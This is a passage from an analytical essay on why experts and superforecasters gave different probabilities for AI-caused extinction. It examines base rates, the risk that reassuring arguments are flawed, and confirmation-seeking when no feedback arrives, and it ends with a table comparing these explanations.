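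The outside view can give very different answers, depending on which events count as similar. For an event that has never occurred, a simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of it happening on the next occasion at 1 ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of occasions so far. Our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years, or about 3,850 periods as long as the one from the tournament to 2100, so the rule gives a 0.026% chance of extinction by 2100. If we instead count technologies that serious people thought might end the world, and suppose there have been twenty, the rule gives 4.5% for the next one, about 175 times as much. A record of survival is also less reassuring than it looks, because we could not have observed any other record.

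If the groups mainly disagree about method, they should agree where there is plenty of past data and disagree where there isn't, whether or not the outcome is frightening. That is roughly what happened in the tournament. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress, as one would expect from people who distrust claims that this time is different. A difference in method can also explain why estimates of different risks are correlated, since someone persuaded by a story about how AI could kill everyone may be persuaded by a similar story about nuclear war.

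Field found signs of a related disagreement in his respondents' beliefs, which tended to cluster around seeing AI as a tool that people control or as an agent that they might not. Safety researchers also agreed much more strongly than academics that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, averaging 3.57 out of 5 against 2.40. Because that belief isn't about anyone dying, a different view of the technology explains its link with concern about catastrophe more easily than dread does.

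Severity could still influence the choice of method. A person may feel that relying on the historical record is fine for elections but reckless when everyone could die, and so give more weight to the details of how AI might go wrong. The stakes would then raise their probability, even though each step of their reasoning looked like ordinary argument. A researcher could test this by asking the same people about harmless events with no precedent, such as whether a new energy technology will supply half the world's electricity by 2100. People whose method depends on the stakes would rely on the historical record for the electricity question but not for extinction.

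Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither past events nor theory can produce a usable probability of extinction from AI. They say nothing that has happened is similar enough to it, and no accepted theory connects facts about AI to a probability of disaster. They contrast this with asteroids, where astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture. For AI, they say, forecasters can only guess, and the results mostly reflect "how much different samples of participants fret about AI."

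Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare disasters. They consider two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher on one common scoring rule, and around a trillion on another. Someone who greatly exaggerates the probability of rare disasters, whether from dread or habit, could therefore have an excellent record.

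This is a strong argument against treating 3% as a measurement. It is a weaker argument that 3% is too high, because evidence too weak to support 3% can't support 0.38% or one in a million either. The essay leaves out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that people who want restrictive policies have to justify their estimates. A reader objected that uncertainty could make an estimate too low as well as too high, which seems correct if the question is what to believe rather than what a government may impose. Weak evidence leaves more room for other influences on an estimate, including temperament, social circle and dread of a severe outcome, but it doesn't show which of them had an effect.

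### When a reassuring argument might be wrong

An estimate can also rise a great deal because someone has allowed for their own mistakes. Suppose a report concludes that some disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the reassuring argument being sound. Then

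P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument has a flaw.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% chance of disaster if it is. The first part of the sum is still about one in a billion. The second is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the total is about 0.05%, or 500,000 times the report's figure. This calculation does not depend on how bad the disaster would be. Ord and colleagues use more cautious numbers, one in a thousand for each of the two guesses, and still get a result a thousand times the report's figure.

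A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher. Studies imply that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the calculation. The reassuring arguments about AI, such as that people will switch off a dangerous system, are much less formal than a dose calculation and probably fail more often.

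The formula can also produce both tournament medians. Suppose everyone agrees that the main reassuring arguments would make extinction practically impossible if they were sound, and that there is a 7.6% chance that they aren't. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance if the arguments are unsound will arrive at an overall chance of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. Someone who thinks it has a 39% chance in that case will arrive at 3%, the experts' median. The whole gap would come from how likely each group thinks extinction is if the arguments are unsound.

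Very low estimates look harder to defend on this approach. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. If the risk would be 5% were their reasoning flawed, the chance of a flaw can be no more than 1 in 50,000, and few arguments about the future deserve that much trust. The estimate is easier to defend if the risk by 2030 would be tiny even with a flaw. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction given the flaw is one in a million.

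The same doubt should lower very high estimates. Someone might have an argument that implies a 99% chance of disaster, but think there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and that the risk is 5% if it is. Their overall estimate should then be about 80% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 5%).

People can also differ in how they summarize their uncertainty. Suppose two people each find the same three views of AI equally plausible, and these views imply risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. One might report the average, about 3.4%, which is the coherent answer for the same reason as in the formula. The other might report the middle value, 0.1%, because they may feel it expresses their view better. Their answers would then differ by a factor of about 34, even though their beliefs are identical.

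Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, or the risk if it is. The 1% and 5% above are indeed guesses. If we replace the 5% with 0.01%, the answer falls from 0.05% to one in a million. A guess about what happens when all the reassuring arguments fail is also the kind that dread could inflate, because there is so little evidence to constrain it.

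Severity also affects whether people bother with the calculation. Ord and colleagues say that the adjustment is worth making only when the stakes are very high, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to matter. People may therefore look hard for flaws in a reassuring argument about extinction and accept an equally good argument about something minor. This would technically be a severity effect, because the consequences would have raised the estimate by prompting the extra thought. But it would make the estimate more accurate, which isn't what critics mean when they say that horror inflates the numbers.

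### Looking for support where nobody can check

Tournament participants shared their arguments for months, but their views mostly did not converge, as those of people who reason well and share evidence usually should. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon check their accuracy, which would help explain the lasting disagreement. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, describes existential risk as a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

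This mechanism could bias either side. A worried expert can collect examples of AI systems misbehaving, and a sceptic can collect failed predictions of doom. The published evidence is about the worried side. A matching bias among sceptics would be harder to see, because probabilities can't fall below zero. For example, a rise from 10% to 30% is a change of 20 percentage points, while a fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is a change of less than a tenth of a point, even though it is larger as a factor.

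Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. They described slow comment threads, large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, and waits of more than a week for feedback, by which time one participant had forgotten the details of the question. One former participant wondered whether team identities had made people stubborn. But opponents in the smaller 2023 study had long video calls, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that neither side moved substantially towards the other, so a bad format can't fully explain the lack of agreement.

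If distant feedback were the main cause of the gap, the gap should be larger for later dates. It is in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' estimates of AI extinction was far larger for 2030 than for 2100. Distant feedback also explains why the disagreement lasted better than why it exists, because it requires people to start with different views. Something else has to explain why experts started with higher estimates.

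Dread could lead people to start with a high estimate, which they would then keep by looking for confirmation. But severity could also lower estimates, because the thought that everyone might die is unpleasant, and people who want to stop thinking about it have a motive to look for reassurance and stop when they find some. The lack of feedback would leave those low estimates uncorrected, just as it does high ones.

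The table sets each explanation, including severity, against four findings.

| Explanation | Experts higher on AI extinction | Experts higher on harmless AI milestones | High estimates for one risk go with high estimates for others | Few people changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity effect | Only if stronger in experts | No, except indirectly | Yes | Only if dread has become a settled belief |
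| Selection | Yes | Yes, if the field attracts people who expect a lot from AI | Only if it selects for temperament or general worry | Not by itself |
| Anchoring on earlier forecasts | Only if experts are more susceptible | Unclear | Partly, through habits with numbers | Partly |
| Base rates against causal argument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each side discounts the other's kind of evidence |
| Doubt about one's own model | Only if experts doubt the reassurance more or expect worse if it fails | Partly, for very unlikely milestones | Yes | No |
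| Search for confirmation without feedback | Only if the groups start with different views | No, when the answer comes soon | Partly | Yes |
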